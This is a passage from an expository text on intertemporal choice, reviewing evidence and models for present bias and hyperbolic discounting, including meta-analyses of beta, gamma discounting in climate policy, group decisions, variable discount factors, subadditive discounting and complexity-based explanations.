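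Halevy doubts that the experiment isolates a difference between work and money. Participants made the first decisions in the laboratory and the later ones online, and the computer was nine times as likely to select a later decision as an early one. Attitudes to risk could therefore have affected the comparison. He notes that in a follow-up without the unequal odds, the gap between plans and later choices was significant only at high exchange rates. Present bias may also be only part of why people put off work. In another experiment with real tasks, Gibson told people about their own past choices. Their reactions were consistent with optimism about the future, but not with present bias as the only cause.

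A recent experiment suggests that choosing at random which decision counts can hide present bias. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days in advance and again just before the work was to start. In most designs, each choice has only some chance of counting, so its consequence is immediate but uncertain. Reddinger included a decision that was certain to take effect immediately, and found far greater present bias there. If his result holds up, experiments that pick one decision at random, as nearly all of those described here do, have underestimated present bias.

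The contrast between money and consumption also weakens when participants are poor. Cheung, Tymula and Wang offered money, healthy food and unhealthy food to 697 high-school students from low-income families in China. Students allocated 4.2% more food and 7% more money to the sooner date when they decided on that date than when they decided in advance. Other experiments may have found little present bias for money because their participants were richer. Teenagers with no savings may also spend money as soon as they receive it, which would make it a better stand-in for consumption than it is for students at a leading American university.

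In the health studies that Story and colleagues review, between 3% and 10% of people typically preferred to have an illness sooner or an improvement later, the reverse of usual discounting. Many people also choose to get an unavoidable pain over with, perhaps because waiting for it is unpleasant. In one study, 85% of respondents did not significantly discount a flu-like illness and 83% did not discount a parking fine, so a single discount factor of 1 would describe those responses well enough. Discount rates for health and money were only weakly correlated across people, with coefficients of about 0.06 to 0.28 in one set of comparisons, so a person's impatience about money is a poor predictor of their impatience about health.

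### Average present bias

Imai, Rutter and Camerer collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used convex budgets. Cheung, Tymula and Wang included studies using any method and found 81 estimates in 62 papers (*Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, 2021). They later expanded the collection to 86 studies (*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, 2025). In every case below, the average is lower for other rewards than for money. The figures in brackets allow for selective reporting, the tendency of researchers and journals to leave unexpected results unpublished.

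| Meta-analysis | Average β for money | Average β for other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | 0.98 (0.99 to 1.00) | 0.88 (0.90 to 0.99), work only |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2021 | 0.82 (0.87) | 0.66 |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2025 | (0.94) | 0.75 |

The correction for selective reporting relies on the least precise studies. By chance alone, their estimates should be too high as often as too low. If they average well below the more precise estimates, some high estimates have probably gone unreported. Imai and colleagues found this pattern and judged the selective reporting modest overall, but stronger for work than for money. The size of the correction depends on the method. One raises β for work from 0.88 to 0.99, which would leave almost no present bias, while two others give 0.90 and 0.93.

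The 2021 averages are lower partly because they include older methods. Cheung and colleagues found that convex budgets gave values of β closer to 1 than lists of choices did, but the difference was no longer significant once they controlled for other features of the studies. Real and hypothetical choices did not give significantly different values. Of the estimates for money, 57% were significantly below 1, 36% did not differ significantly from 1, and 7% were significantly above 1.

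The 2025 averages are the best current guide because they draw on the most studies and account for missing results. The 95% confidence interval for money runs from 0.905 to 0.972, which excludes both the strong bias of the 2021 average and no bias. The interval for other rewards runs from 0.643 to 0.857, and Cheung and colleagues found no sign of selective reporting for these rewards. Present bias for work was stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards such as food.

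A person with a β of 0.938 and negligible further discounting values 12 euros tomorrow at 11.26 euros now, so she would choose them over 10 euros today. With a β of 0.75, she would value 12 units of some other reward tomorrow at 9 units now, and would take 10 units today instead. The average β would therefore predict the reversal that began this discussion for other rewards but not for money. In the two-part mixture that reproduces the beta-delta formula, a discount factor of zero gets about 6% of the weight for money and 25% for other rewards.

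Even if β is close to 1, people may not apply one constant discount factor at every delay, because β measures only the extra weight on the present. In Thaler's data, discount rates kept falling between one year and ten. Convex budget experiments have seldom covered such long periods. In half of the studies that Imai and colleagues took their estimates from, the longest gap between the two payments was 56 days or less. A mixture of a monthly and a yearly horizon could easily go unnoticed in such data.

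### How many people show decreasing impatience

An average β of 0.94 could mean that everyone has a slight present bias or that a few people have a strong one. Halevy's experiment helps separate these possibilities because he classified each student individually. In weekly tutorials at the University of British Columbia, first-year students chose between 100 dollars immediately and various sums from 99 to 110 dollars a week later. They also chose between 100 dollars in four weeks and the same range of sums in five weeks. The students had to attend the tutorials anyway, so collecting a later payment required no extra trip.

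On average, the students began to prefer waiting at 103.68 dollars when the sooner payment was immediate and at 104.21 when it was four weeks away. If anything, they were slightly more patient when the money was available immediately, though chance could explain the difference. When Halevy asked about immediate payments again four weeks later, the average had risen to 104.92. The table counts a student's impatience as constant if she switched at the same amount for both pairs of dates in the first session. It also includes Halevy's repeat of the experiment with 59 other students and two experiments that Augenblick and colleagues summarise. Of those two experiments, the one by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) used hypothetical money, and the one by Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger (2010) used real payments.

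| Experiment | Decreasing impatience | Constant | Increasing impatience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halevy, 117 students | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Halevy, 59 students | 25% | 58% | 17% |
| Ashraf, Karlan and Yin | 28% | 53% | 19% |
| Meier and Sprenger | 36% | 55% | 9% |

A constant factor fits the answers of a little over half the people in each experiment. This is partly because there were few questions and the steps between amounts were coarse, but Halevy's lists were fine enough to detect a present bias of average size. A student with a β of 0.94 and little other discounting would have asked for about 106 dollars if the wait began today, but hardly more than 100 if it began in week four. If differences of one dollar count as ties, the number of students with constant impatience in his main experiment rises from 66 to 80, while 14 show decreasing impatience and 23 increasing impatience. The shares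 vary more in other studies. Halevy cites one by Thomas Epper and colleagues in which 54% of people showed decreasing impatience.

These counts all concern money, and decreasing impatience may be more common for food or work, where the average β is lower. The people in the last column are a problem for any theory that gives everyone several horizons, because no mixture with fixed weights can produce increasing impatience. Some of them probably answered carelessly. Careless answers should create false cases of decreasing impatience about as often as false cases of increasing impatience, and so should a discount factor that varies from one answer to the next. If such answers accounted for everyone in the last column, subtracting an equal share from the first would leave 27% of Meier and Sprenger's participants with genuine decreasing impatience, 9% of those in the hypothetical experiment, about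 8% in Halevy's repeat and none in his main experiment.

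## Discount factors that vary between people or between choices

Halevy classified his students one at a time, which avoids the misleading curves that group averages can produce. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, illustrate the problem with a household of two exponential discounters. Constantine's daily discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. They must choose between getting 10 units of satisfaction each on one day and 15 units each the day after.

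| | 10 today | 15 tomorrow | 10 tomorrow | 15 in two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Constantine | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Value to Patience | 10 | 12 | 8 | 9.6 |
| Total | 20 | 19.5 | 13 | 13.35 |

Constantine prefers the 10 for both pairs of dates, and Patience always prefers the 15. Their combined valuation is higher for the 10 when it is available today, but higher for the 15 when both options are delayed by another day. Their average valuation of a reward retains 65% of its value over the first day of delay, 68% of the remainder over the second and 72% of what is then left over the third. A single person who weighted the two discount factors equally would have the same discount function, so average valuations could not distinguish her from the couple.

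### Economists' advice on climate policy

The best-known use of such averaging is in public policy. Martin Weitzman emailed economists to ask what real interest rate governments should use to discount the costs and benefits of projects against climate change. He received 2,160 answers, which ranged from -3% to 27% a year and averaged about 4%. He then averaged the discount functions that these rates imply, e^(-rt), instead of the rates themselves. He concluded in *Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2001) that society's discount rate should fall substantially over time even if every economist believes in a constant rate.

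The answers roughly follow a gamma distribution, so the average of the discount factors they imply is close to the generalised hyperbola of Loewenstein and Prelec. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, fitted the distribution to the positive answers. The resulting curve is equivalent to a constant rate of 4.00% for a cost one year away, 3.29% for thirty years, 2.41% for a hundred and 1.27% for four hundred. On this curve, damage of 1,000 dollars a century from now has a present value of about 90 dollars, compared with 18 dollars at a flat 4%. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) describes the very long run as a "dictatorship of the patient", in which only the economists who favour low rates still affect the average.

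Freeman and Groom argue that Weitzman's question was ambiguous. Some economists may have answered with their ethical views about future generations, and others with forecasts of interest rates. Asking more people would not reduce ethical disagreement, so averaging the discount functions is defensible in that case, although a majority vote would favour the median rate at every delay. Errors in separate forecasts, however, partly cancel out, so a large survey should leave little uncertainty about the true rate and little reason for the discount rate to fall at longer delays. Freeman and Groom calculated that even if the forecasts overlapped so much that they contained only as much information as twelve independent ones, the rate for four hundred years would be 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method. His method makes the estimated cost of a tonne of carbon emissions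 three times as high.

Britain, France and Norway use Weitzman's rule to evaluate long-term policies, but Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, objects that no social preference within the standard theory of discounted expected utility supports it in general. The survey contains no evidence about how any of the economists discount their own rewards. Each gave a single rate, and the decline comes entirely from the differences between those rates.

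### Groups that decide together

Jackson and Yariv prove that if a group's members have different discount factors, any decision rule that respects unanimous preferences and does not simply copy one member leads to time-inconsistent choices. This holds even if the rule does not add up the members' valuations. One step in the reasoning is that if the group values plans with its own discount function, respecting unanimity requires that function to be a weighted average of the members' functions, and therefore not exponential.

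This conclusion depends on the group using the same rule every day. Suppose Constantine and Patience plan today to wait for the 15 in two days. With equal weights, they would take the 10 tomorrow instead. If tomorrow they weighted Constantine's valuation by 0.5 and Patience's by 0.8, the 10 would be worth 13 and the 15 would be worth 13.35, so they would keep to the plan. In Halevy's terms, they would gain time consistency by giving up time invariance. Patience would also have more say in the household each day.

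Voting causes a different problem. Suppose three people with discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 vote on plans that give each of them set amounts of satisfaction today, tomorrow and the day after.

| Plan | Satisfaction on the three days | Value at 0.1 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 4, 13 | 12.53 | 17.25 | 26.13 |
| B | 11, 10, 7 | 12.07 | 17.75 | 25.67 |
| C | 10, 10, 10 | 11.10 | 17.50 | 27.10 |

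Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Jackson and Yariv show that such cycles arise under any voting rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator, unless the choice of plans is very restricted.

*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports experiments in which each participant acted as a planner and chose a stream of payments for a group whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. About a third chose as if they were maximising the total value to the group, and the rest also took account of inequality. Adding up other people's valuations is enough to produce present bias, so the planners' bias need not reflect their own impatience.

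Jackson and Yariv suggest that one person may resemble such a group, with several motives that discount at different rates. International Growth Centre (2024) traces this idea in economics to Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's 1981 model of a far-sighted "planner" and a short-sighted "doer" within the same person. The analogy leads to a mixture in valuation only if the person values each plan by adding up the valuations from each motive. If a vote among the motives settled each choice instead, the person could prefer plan A to B, B to C and C to A. A mixture rules out this cycle because it gives each plan a single value.

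### Two kinds of chooser in one sample

Researchers can also pool people's answers without assuming that everyone discounts in the same way. Coller, Harrison and Rutström (2010), in *Latent Process Heterogeneity in Discounting Behavior*, asked 87 students at the University of South Carolina to choose between 500 dollars today and a larger sum later. Each student made fifteen choices, at interest rates from 2% to 100% a year. Delays ranged from one to sixty days, but each student faced only one. To allow for the declining value of extra money, the researchers used choices that other students at the university had made between lotteries.

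They then assumed that an exponential chooser had produced each answer with probability π and a quasi-hyperbolic chooser with probability 1 - π:

P(answer) = π · P(answer if exponential) + (1 - π) · P(answer if quasi-hyperbolic)

The best estimate of π was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.74), so the data are compatible with an even split. Both kinds of chooser had a discount rate of about 12% a year, and the quasi-hyperbolic choosers had a β of 0.94. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic model to everybody gave a β of 0.987, much closer to 1, the value for no present bias.

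Statisticians call this a mixture model. It combines two kinds of chooser, each with one discount function, rather than several discount functions within one person's valuation. The 59% therefore does not measure how any one person divides her weight between horizons. It is strictly a share of answers, which Coller and colleagues interpret as a share of people.

It is impossible to tell from the data which students belong to which group. Each student faced only one delay, so a steep exponential curve fits her answers as well as a milder one with an extra β. The estimates also imply that the quasi-hyperbolic choosers would hardly ever wait. Under the estimated utility function, such a student would need nearly 570 dollars to wait one day, but even at an interest rate of 100% a year, the later payment for a one-day delay was only about 501 dollars. Students who needed cash that day would have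 given the same answers, as would students who doubted they would receive the later payment, although the experimenters guaranteed it with a notarised certificate.

### A factor that changes from choice to choice

People often give different answers when they face the same choice twice. Economists usually treat this variation as response noise, meaning errors people make in picking an option after they have valued each one. In *Variable time preference* (2019), He, Golman and Bhatia also let the discount factor itself vary. In their variable exponential model, a person draws a new discount factor for each choice, perhaps because her mood or attention has changed, and then picks an option with some noise.

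Let the sooner option pay x after a delay t and the later option pay y after t + k, with value proportional to money. If the factor on this occasion is γ, the sooner option is worth more by

γ^t · (x - yγ^k)

Suppose a person draws a discount factor γ each time she chooses between a reward x after delay t and a larger reward y after delay t + k. The delay t affects the size of the difference between the two discounted values but not its sign. Without response noise, she takes the sooner reward whenever γ^k is below x/y, and the probability of drawing such a factor doesn't depend on t. If she takes 10 euros today over 12 tomorrow on six occasions out of ten, she will take 10 euros on day ten over 12 on day eleven equally often. Variation in the discount factor therefore doesn't by itself produce decreasing impatience.

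Response noise changes this result. He and colleagues use the logit rule, which makes slips more likely when the options are closer in value. For a given γ, the probability of taking the sooner reward is

1 / (1 + e^(-θγ^t(x - yγ^k)))

where a higher θ means less noise. The overall probability is the average of this expression over all the factors the person might draw. As t increases, γ^t shrinks fastest for the low factors, which are the ones that favour the sooner reward. On her impatient occasions she becomes almost indifferent between two distant rewards, while on her patient occasions she still clearly prefers to wait.

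For example, suppose that a woman's monthly discount factor is equally likely to be 0.23 or 0.73, that θ is 1, and that she chooses between receiving $5 and receiving $10 a month later. The table gives the probability that she takes the $5.

| | Factor 0.23 | Factor 0.73 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 now or 10 in one month | 94% | 9% | 51% |
| 5 in one month or 10 in two | 65% | 16% | 40% |

She takes the 5 dollars slightly more than half the time when she can have them now, but usually waits when both payments are a month further away. Without noise, both overall figures would be 50%. With noise but a fixed discount factor, postponing both payments would bring her choices closer to an even split without changing which option she chose more often.

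He and colleagues searched a wide range of discount factors, noise levels, amounts and delays for such switches in which option was chosen more often. The model produced decreasing impatience in 0.73% of cases and never produced increasing impatience. In most of the other cases, one option had such a large advantage that postponement did not change which was more popular.

The effect depends on the form of the noise. Under the logit rule, the chance of a slip depends on the absolute difference in value, which shrinks with delay. Coller and colleagues used a rule in which it depends on the ratio of the two values. The term γ^t cancels out of that ratio, so postponement would not change the choices at all, however much the factor varied. The logit rule also implies, implausibly, that the woman in the example chooses almost at random at long delays. Offered 5 dollars in twelve months or 10 in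 thirteen, she takes the 5 dollars 49% of the time, up from a low of 38% when both payments are postponed by two months.

### How well the variable model fits

He and colleagues ran two experiments to compare their model with its rivals. They recruited 44 American undergraduates for the first and 45 for the second, then excluded those who always chose the sooner payment or always chose the later one, which left 39 and 42. Each student faced 60 pairs of hypothetical payments four times. The sooner payment was 100 dollars after 0, 3, 6 or 9 months, and the later one came 3, 6 or 9 months after that. In 12 of the pairs the later payment was smaller, so nobody had a reason to choose it.

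There was little decreasing impatience to explain. When those 12 pairs are left out, students in the first experiment chose the later payment 65.9% of the time when the sooner one was immediate and 67.8% when it was nine months away. In the second experiment the share rose from 47.6% to 49.1%. Only seven of the 81 students showed clear decreasing impatience, and none showed clear increasing impatience. The gap between the payments mattered much more than the delay before the sooner one. At the same annual interest rates, lengthening the gap from three months to nine raised the share of choices for the later payment from 57.5% to 73.0% in the first experiment and from 37.8% to 58.0% in the second.

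The table compares the models on all 60 pairs. Each score is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the students' answers, averaged over the model's possible parameter values. This averaging penalizes needless parameters. Scores closer to zero are better. The percentages show the share of students each model fitted best.

| Model | Score, first experiment | Score, second experiment | Best fit, first | Best fit, second |
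|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable exponential | -3011 | -3391 | 21% | 24% |
| Variable quasi-hyperbolic | -3042 | -3451 | 21% | 5% |
| Generalised hyperbola | -3052 | -3428 | 38% | 19% |
| Exponential, fixed factor | -3070 | -3401 | 10% | 26% |
| Hyperbola with delay raised to a power | -3085 | -3444 | 0% | 10% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | -3112 | -3460 | 0% | 2% |
| Simple hyperbola | -3274 | -3746 | 10% | 14% |

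The variable exponential model had the best total score in both experiments, even when He and colleagues left out the pairs in which the later payment was smaller. Much of its lead came from students whose choices gave especially strong evidence. In the first experiment, the choices of 18 students clearly favoured the variable exponential model over the simple hyperbola and those of 20 favoured the hyperbola, but the evidence from the 18 was much stronger on average.

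The generalised hyperbola was the best model for the largest number of students, 28% across the two experiments against 22% for the variable exponential. This hyperbola is equivalent to an average of exponential discount functions whose rates follow a gamma distribution, so the results do not rule out several horizons for at least some people. The comparison was also uneven, because the hyperbolas had only response noise while the variable exponential model had a second source of variation. The experiments did not test a hyperbola whose steepness varied from choice to choice, although they did test a quasi-hyperbolic model with varying β and δ. In the first experiment, data from 22 of the 39 students clearly favoured the variable exponential model over this more complex model, while data from eight favoured the more complex one. However, present bias is usually weak for money, so choices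 about food or work might have given a different result.

### Choices with an obviously worse option

Students chose a payment that was both smaller and later than the alternative 3.8% of the time in the first experiment and 4.7% in the second. The variable exponential model predicted 6.1% and 5.5%, which was closer than the fixed exponential and hyperbolic models, which have only response noise and predicted between 6.9% and 11.6%. A varying discount factor explains hesitation over a real trade-off without implying equal hesitation when one option is better at every discount factor. In a model with only response noise, both kinds of hesitation must come from response errors.

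He and colleagues used this difference in their third experiment to test strong stochastic transitivity, a condition on how often a person makes each choice. If she chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, she must choose A over C at least as often as she makes either of those choices. Suppose she chooses 120 dollars in three months over 100 today 60% of the time, and 100 dollars today over 95 today 98% of the time. To satisfy the condition, she must choose the 120 over the 95 at least 98% of the time. If her discount factor varies, she may do so only 70% of the time, because when she is impatient, she prefers even 95 dollars today to 120 in three months.

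Models that give each option one fixed value and add logit noise cannot violate the condition. The difference in value between the 120 and the 95 is the sum of the other two differences, so it is at least as large as either, and slips should be no more common for this pair than for the other two. The same is true of a mixture in valuation with fixed weights.

The experiment used these three amounts, with the two smaller payments due after 0, 3, 6 or 9 months and the 120 dollars three months later. Forty-eight undergraduates made every pairwise choice ten times. Most were so consistently patient or impatient that their answers could not reveal a violation. There were 46 cases, from 22 students, that could reveal one. Of these, 39 violated the condition, and 21 of the 22 students violated it at least once. A stricter statistical test found clear violations in 18 of the 46 cases and clear agreement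 with the condition in four, and was inconclusive in the rest.

These violations are evidence against a model with fixed values and logit noise, but they can occur without a varying discount factor. A student with a fixed factor might easily see that 100 dollars today is better than 95 today, yet waver when she has to weigh a larger amount against a longer wait. He and colleagues acknowledge that models in which attention shifts between time periods can also produce the violations.

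### Telling a varying factor from a mixture

If only the discount factor varies, repeated choices can reveal its whole distribution. Suppose someone chooses between 12 euros tomorrow and a smaller sum s today, many times for each of many values of s. If value is proportional to money, the share of occasions on which she takes s is the probability that her factor is below s/12. Lu and Saito (2018), in *Random intertemporal choice*, prove in a more general theory that random choices uniquely determine the distribution of such shocks to discounting. They also derive two conditions, a version of stationarity for random choice and one concerning decreasing impatience, to test whether a person whose discount function varies discounts exponentially on each occasion.

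Response noise makes the inference harder. He and colleagues warn that a person may more often choose the option with the lower value at her average discount factor, so an observer cannot infer her preferences from her most frequent choices without knowing how the noise works.

If postponing both rewards by the same amount reduces a person's share of sooner choices by more than 50 percentage points, this nevertheless rules out a varying exponential factor for almost any kind of noise. Let q be the probability that she draws a factor at which the sooner reward is worth more. Postponing both rewards does not change q. Suppose only that, whatever factor she draws, she picks the better option at least half the time. She then takes the sooner reward between q/2 and q + (1 - q)/2 of the time. These limits are one half apart, so postponement cannot reduce her share of sooner choices by more than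 50 percentage points.

A mixture in valuation has no such limit. If the woman with daily factors of 0.5 and 0.95 made no slips, she would switch from always taking the 10 euros to always taking the 12 once both dates were ten days further away, so the share of her choices going to the 10 euros would fall by 100 points. A fall of more than 50 points in one person's repeated choices would therefore refute the variable exponential model, provided that the dates on offer do not influence which factor she draws. The 50-point limit also applies to a group of exponential discounters who each answer once, so a larger fall in their pooled choices would show that not everyone in the group is exponential.

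The opposite result would count against a mixture. Suppose someone almost never picks a smaller, later payment, which suggests that she makes few slips, yet takes the 10 euros about 60% of the time for both pairs of dates. A varying factor predicts this pattern. A mixture with fixed weights could produce a 60% share today only if she valued the two options almost equally, and she would then clearly prefer the 12 euros once both dates were ten days later.

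## Explanations that need no second horizon

Experimenters look for hyperbolic discounting in two ways. Some lengthen a single delay that begins today, as Thaler did, and check whether the discount per month falls. Others keep the gap between two payments fixed and move both payments further away. If a person has a discount function D, the two methods must agree, because the first measures D(t) and the second measures D(t + 1)/D(t), which can be calculated from D.

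Thaler's answers imply that the second effect should be very large. If value is proportional to money, someone who wanted 20 dollars instead of 15 for waiting a month from today would accept about 15.10 instead of 15 for a typical month's wait between the first year and the tenth. Yet in experiments by He and colleagues, moving both payments further away hardly changed the students' choices, while lengthening the gap between them changed many. The length of a wait seems to matter much more than its distance from today, contrary to what a mixture of discount factors predicts.

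### Dividing a delay into parts

The psychologist Daniel Read proposed that people discount more over a delay in total when they consider it in parts than when they consider it as a whole. He called this subadditive discounting. No discount function allows it. If M is a date between S and L, then

[D(M)/D(S)] · [D(L)/D(M)] = D(L)/D(S)

so the parts always multiply to the whole. In Read's formula, the proportion of value that a person keeps depends only on the length of the interval:

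F = e^(-a(L - S)^q), with q between 0 and 1

For a delay that begins today, Read's formula gives the curve e^(-at^q), which is a mixture of exponentials. The formula and the mixture differ only when the sooner payment is also in the future, because the formula measures the wait from that payment instead of from today.

The formula can also produce choices that go round in a circle. Peter Roelofsma and Read offered people 7 guilders in one week, 8 in two weeks, 9 in four weeks and 10 in seven weeks, in pairs. In the most common cycle, people took the sooner payment in each neighbouring pair but preferred the 10 guilders to the 7. The formula gives the same choices with a = 0.14 per week and q = 0.5:

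| Choice | Gap | Later payment's value at the sooner date | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in week 1 or 8 in week 2 | 1 week | 6.95 | 7 |
| 8 in week 2 or 9 in week 4 | 2 weeks | 7.38 | 8 |
| 9 in week 4 or 10 in week 7 | 3 weeks | 7.85 | 9 |
| 7 in week 1 or 10 in week 7 | 6 weeks | 7.10 | 10 |

A payment keeps 71% of its value when discounted over the six weeks as a whole, but only 56% when discounted over the three parts in turn. A mixture gives each payment one value, so it cannot produce the cycle. A person whose discount factor varied could produce it by accident, but only if her weekly factor were below 0.875 for the first choice and above 0.942 for the last.

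Read (2001), in *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?*, found strong evidence of subadditive discounting in three experiments, but no evidence of declining impatience. Read and Roelofsma (2003), in *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting*, found subadditivity again when people stated the amount that would make two payments equally attractive, but also weak evidence that patience increased as the payments moved further into the future.

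Simple interest is one possible source of the effect. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, point out that even a perfectly patient person who can lend money at simple interest k should value a payment after delay d at 1/(1 + kd) of its amount. At 10% a week, she would want 120 dollars in two weeks instead of 100 now. If she considered each week separately, she would want 110 after the first and then 121 after the second. Her valuations follow a hyperbola as the delay lengthens, but delaying both payments equally would not change her choice between them, because she earns interest only after receiving the sooner one.

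Neither formula covers all the evidence. In *Discounting by Intervals* (Scholten and Read, 2006), students chose between hypothetical payments of 500 pounds in one week, 525 in two, 550 in three and 575 in four. Twelve of the 120 showed the opposite cycle, waiting over the short intervals but not over the longer one, and five showed a subadditive cycle. Chance alone would have produced about seven and five. The evidence for this excess is weak (p = 0.06), but a second experiment supported it. For each interval, 42 students chose repeatedly between 500 pounds and a later sum until the two were about equally attractive. The average proportion of value kept per week was:

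| Interval | Starting in week 1 | Starting in week 15 |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Three weeks | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Seventeen weeks | 0.96 | not tested |

The discount per week was greatest over three weeks, so discounting was superadditive over short intervals and subadditive over long ones. Distance also had an effect, as the students were more patient about intervals that started in week 15. Scholten and Read observe that interval length had an effect in every relevant study, but distance did in only some. They add that most of the positive results on distance came from comparing an immediate payment with a delayed one.

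### Compressed time

Another explanation keeps exponential discounting but changes the clock. People may perceive the difference between ten and eleven days as smaller than the difference between today and tomorrow, much as they notice an extra candle less in a bright room. In 2005 Taiki Takahashi proposed that people discount exponentially in perceived time, which grows with the logarithm of real time. Let the perceived length of a delay t be

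s(t) = (1/α) · ln(1 + αt)

For very short delays this is nearly equal to t, and a larger α means more compression. Someone who discounts perceived time at a constant rate b then has the discount function

D(t) = e^(-b·s(t)) = 1/(1 + αt)^(b/α)

This is the generalised hyperbola of Loewenstein and Prelec, and it reduces to the simple hyperbola when b equals α. If both are 0.25, the first day feels like 0.89 days and the eleventh like 0.28 days, so the woman takes 10 euros today over 12 tomorrow but waits for the 12 when both dates are ten days later.

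A gamma distribution of discount rates produces exactly the same curve, so no set of choices between dated payments can show whether a person has many rates or one rate and a compressed sense of time. Distinguishing the two requires a measure of perceived time. In *Discounting Time and Time Discounting*, Gal Zauberman and colleagues (2009) asked people how long various future durations felt and how much they would need to be paid to wait. Perceived duration grew more slowly than real duration, and discounting was hyperbolic in calendar time but nearly constant per unit of perceived time. Discounting also became less hyperbolic when the researchers first drew people's attention to duration, a change that a mixture of rates with fixed weights does not explain.

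However, someone who is vague about large quantities in general might compress both judgements of duration and valuations without one causing the other. The account also has a discount function, so it cannot explain subadditivity unless people compress each interval separately. In that case the weight becomes 1/(1 + α(L - S))^(b/α), and distance from today no longer matters.

### Difficult valuations

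Even someone who knows her own discount factor will find it difficult to work out what 50 dollars in seven years is worth now. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested whether this difficulty alone could produce a hyperbola. They replaced each month of delay with a 4% reduction, so participants valued 50 dollars "shrunk" twelve times by 4% instead of 50 dollars in twelve months. Any payment was immediate. The correct answer is 50 · 0.96¹², or about 30.60 dollars, and any other answer could only cost a participant money, whatever her attitude to the future.

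The 500 participants also made the corresponding choices about hypothetical delayed payments, in random order. Enke and colleagues compared the first type of task each participant faced, so that experience with one type could not affect the other. For real delays, the implied annual discount fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year. For the calculations, it fell by 4.8 points for every twelve extra rounds of shrinking, or 86% as much. Participants undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times.

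A tendency to give middling answers is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose someone calculates the right value but then moves her answer a fifth of the way towards 25 dollars. She values 50 dollars shrunk once at 43.40 instead of 48, and 50 dollars shrunk 84 times at 6.30 instead of 1.62. Her answers imply annual discounts of 82% and 26% respectively, although the correct figure is 39% in both cases.

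People who undervalued payments in the calculations also tended to undervalue delayed ones, with a correlation of 0.34 across matching tasks. In separate experiments, 645 people choosing hypothetical money and 500 choosing real food-delivery vouchers also reported how sure they were of each valuation. As the delay rose from about one month to 84 months, the implied annual discount for money fell by a factor of 4.5 in answers that participants doubted and by a factor of 2 in answers they were sure of. The decline was only 10% as strong in answers that participants were certain of and gave consistently when they faced the same choice again as it was in the other answers. When another 302 people had to work out either the amounts or the dates from algebraic expressions within 25 seconds, their choices became more hyperbolic.

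Difficulty may also explain subadditivity. In an earlier version of the paper, Enke and colleagues reported that intransitive choices, like those in the guilder cycle, also arose in the tasks without delays. Enke and Graeber (2021) found that people's uncertainty about their own valuations helped explain such intransitivity in real intertemporal choices, as well as hyperbolic choices in which neither payment was immediate.

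A correlation of 0.34 leaves most of the variation in people's answers about delay unexplained. Two tasks can also produce similar curves for different reasons, especially when only one explicitly asks for repeated multiplication. The confident participants may have differed from the rest in other ways, although individual participants' answers were also less sensitive to delay when they were less sure of them than usual.

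When Enke and colleagues fitted the beta-delta model to the tasks without delays, they obtained a β of 0.85, a stronger "present bias" than the average of 0.94 for money in the largest meta-analysis. An estimate of β that relies only on how valuations change with the length of the delay can therefore reflect poor arithmetic rather than a preference. They found no such distortion when an experimenter moves both payments into the future by the same amount. Halevy used that method in his comparisons, as did Andreoni and Sprenger in their convex budgets, and they found little present bias for money.

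### Rules of thumb

People facing a hard calculation may not attempt it. Scholten and Read, in *The Psychology of Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, argue that people do not value each option separately but compare the options directly, weighing the extra money against the extra time. Keith Ericson and colleagues (2015), in *Money Earlier or Later?*, tested rules of this kind. In their rule, the chance of waiting for the later payment depends on a score:

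score = c + w₁(y - x) + w₂(y - x)/x̄ - w₃(L - S) - w₄(L - S)/t̄

Here x and y are the two payments, S and L are their dates, and x̄ and t̄ are the average payment and average date. The rule combines the absolute difference in each attribute with that difference as a proportion of the average, and it contains no discount function.

If the woman chooses between 10 euros today and 12 tomorrow, the average date is half a day away and the proportional difference in time is 1/0.5 = 2. If the dates are ten and eleven days away, it falls to 1/10.5, or about 0.1, while the amounts stay the same, so she is more likely to wait. Multiplying both payments by a thousand also makes her more likely to wait, because the absolute difference rises from 2 euros to 2,000. A mixture can explain this second change only through the shape of the utility function. The rule also gives the present a special role, because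 the proportional difference between today and any later date is always 2, whether the wait is a day or ten years.

Ericson and colleagues fitted the rule and several discounting models to some choices, then used the fitted models to predict others. The rule predicted better than exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting. It has more adjustable weights, but that alone cannot explain the result, because unnecessary weights usually make predictions of new choices worse.

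The comparison used choices between written amounts of money at written dates, which make such differences easy to see. The pigeons in Mazur's experiments had no such numbers to compare, and someone deciding whether to start a tedious job may not either. The rule also does not show how much people care about the future. If people use it because they cannot work out what a payment in ten years is worth to them, the weights describe how they habitually answer questions, and better information might change their answers without changing what they want.

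### Imprecise forecasts

Gabaix and Laibson, in *Myopia and Discounting* (2022), consider someone who gives future satisfaction full weight but cannot foresee it accurately. She imagines a reward at a delay t and gets an impression of its true value u plus a random error. The variance of the error is σ_ε²·t, so it grows in proportion to the delay. From experience, she also knows that rewards of this kind have an average value μ and a variance σ_u². A Bayesian combines the two by giving her impression the weight

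D(t) = σ_u²/(σ_u² + σ_ε²·t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = σ_ε²/σ_u²

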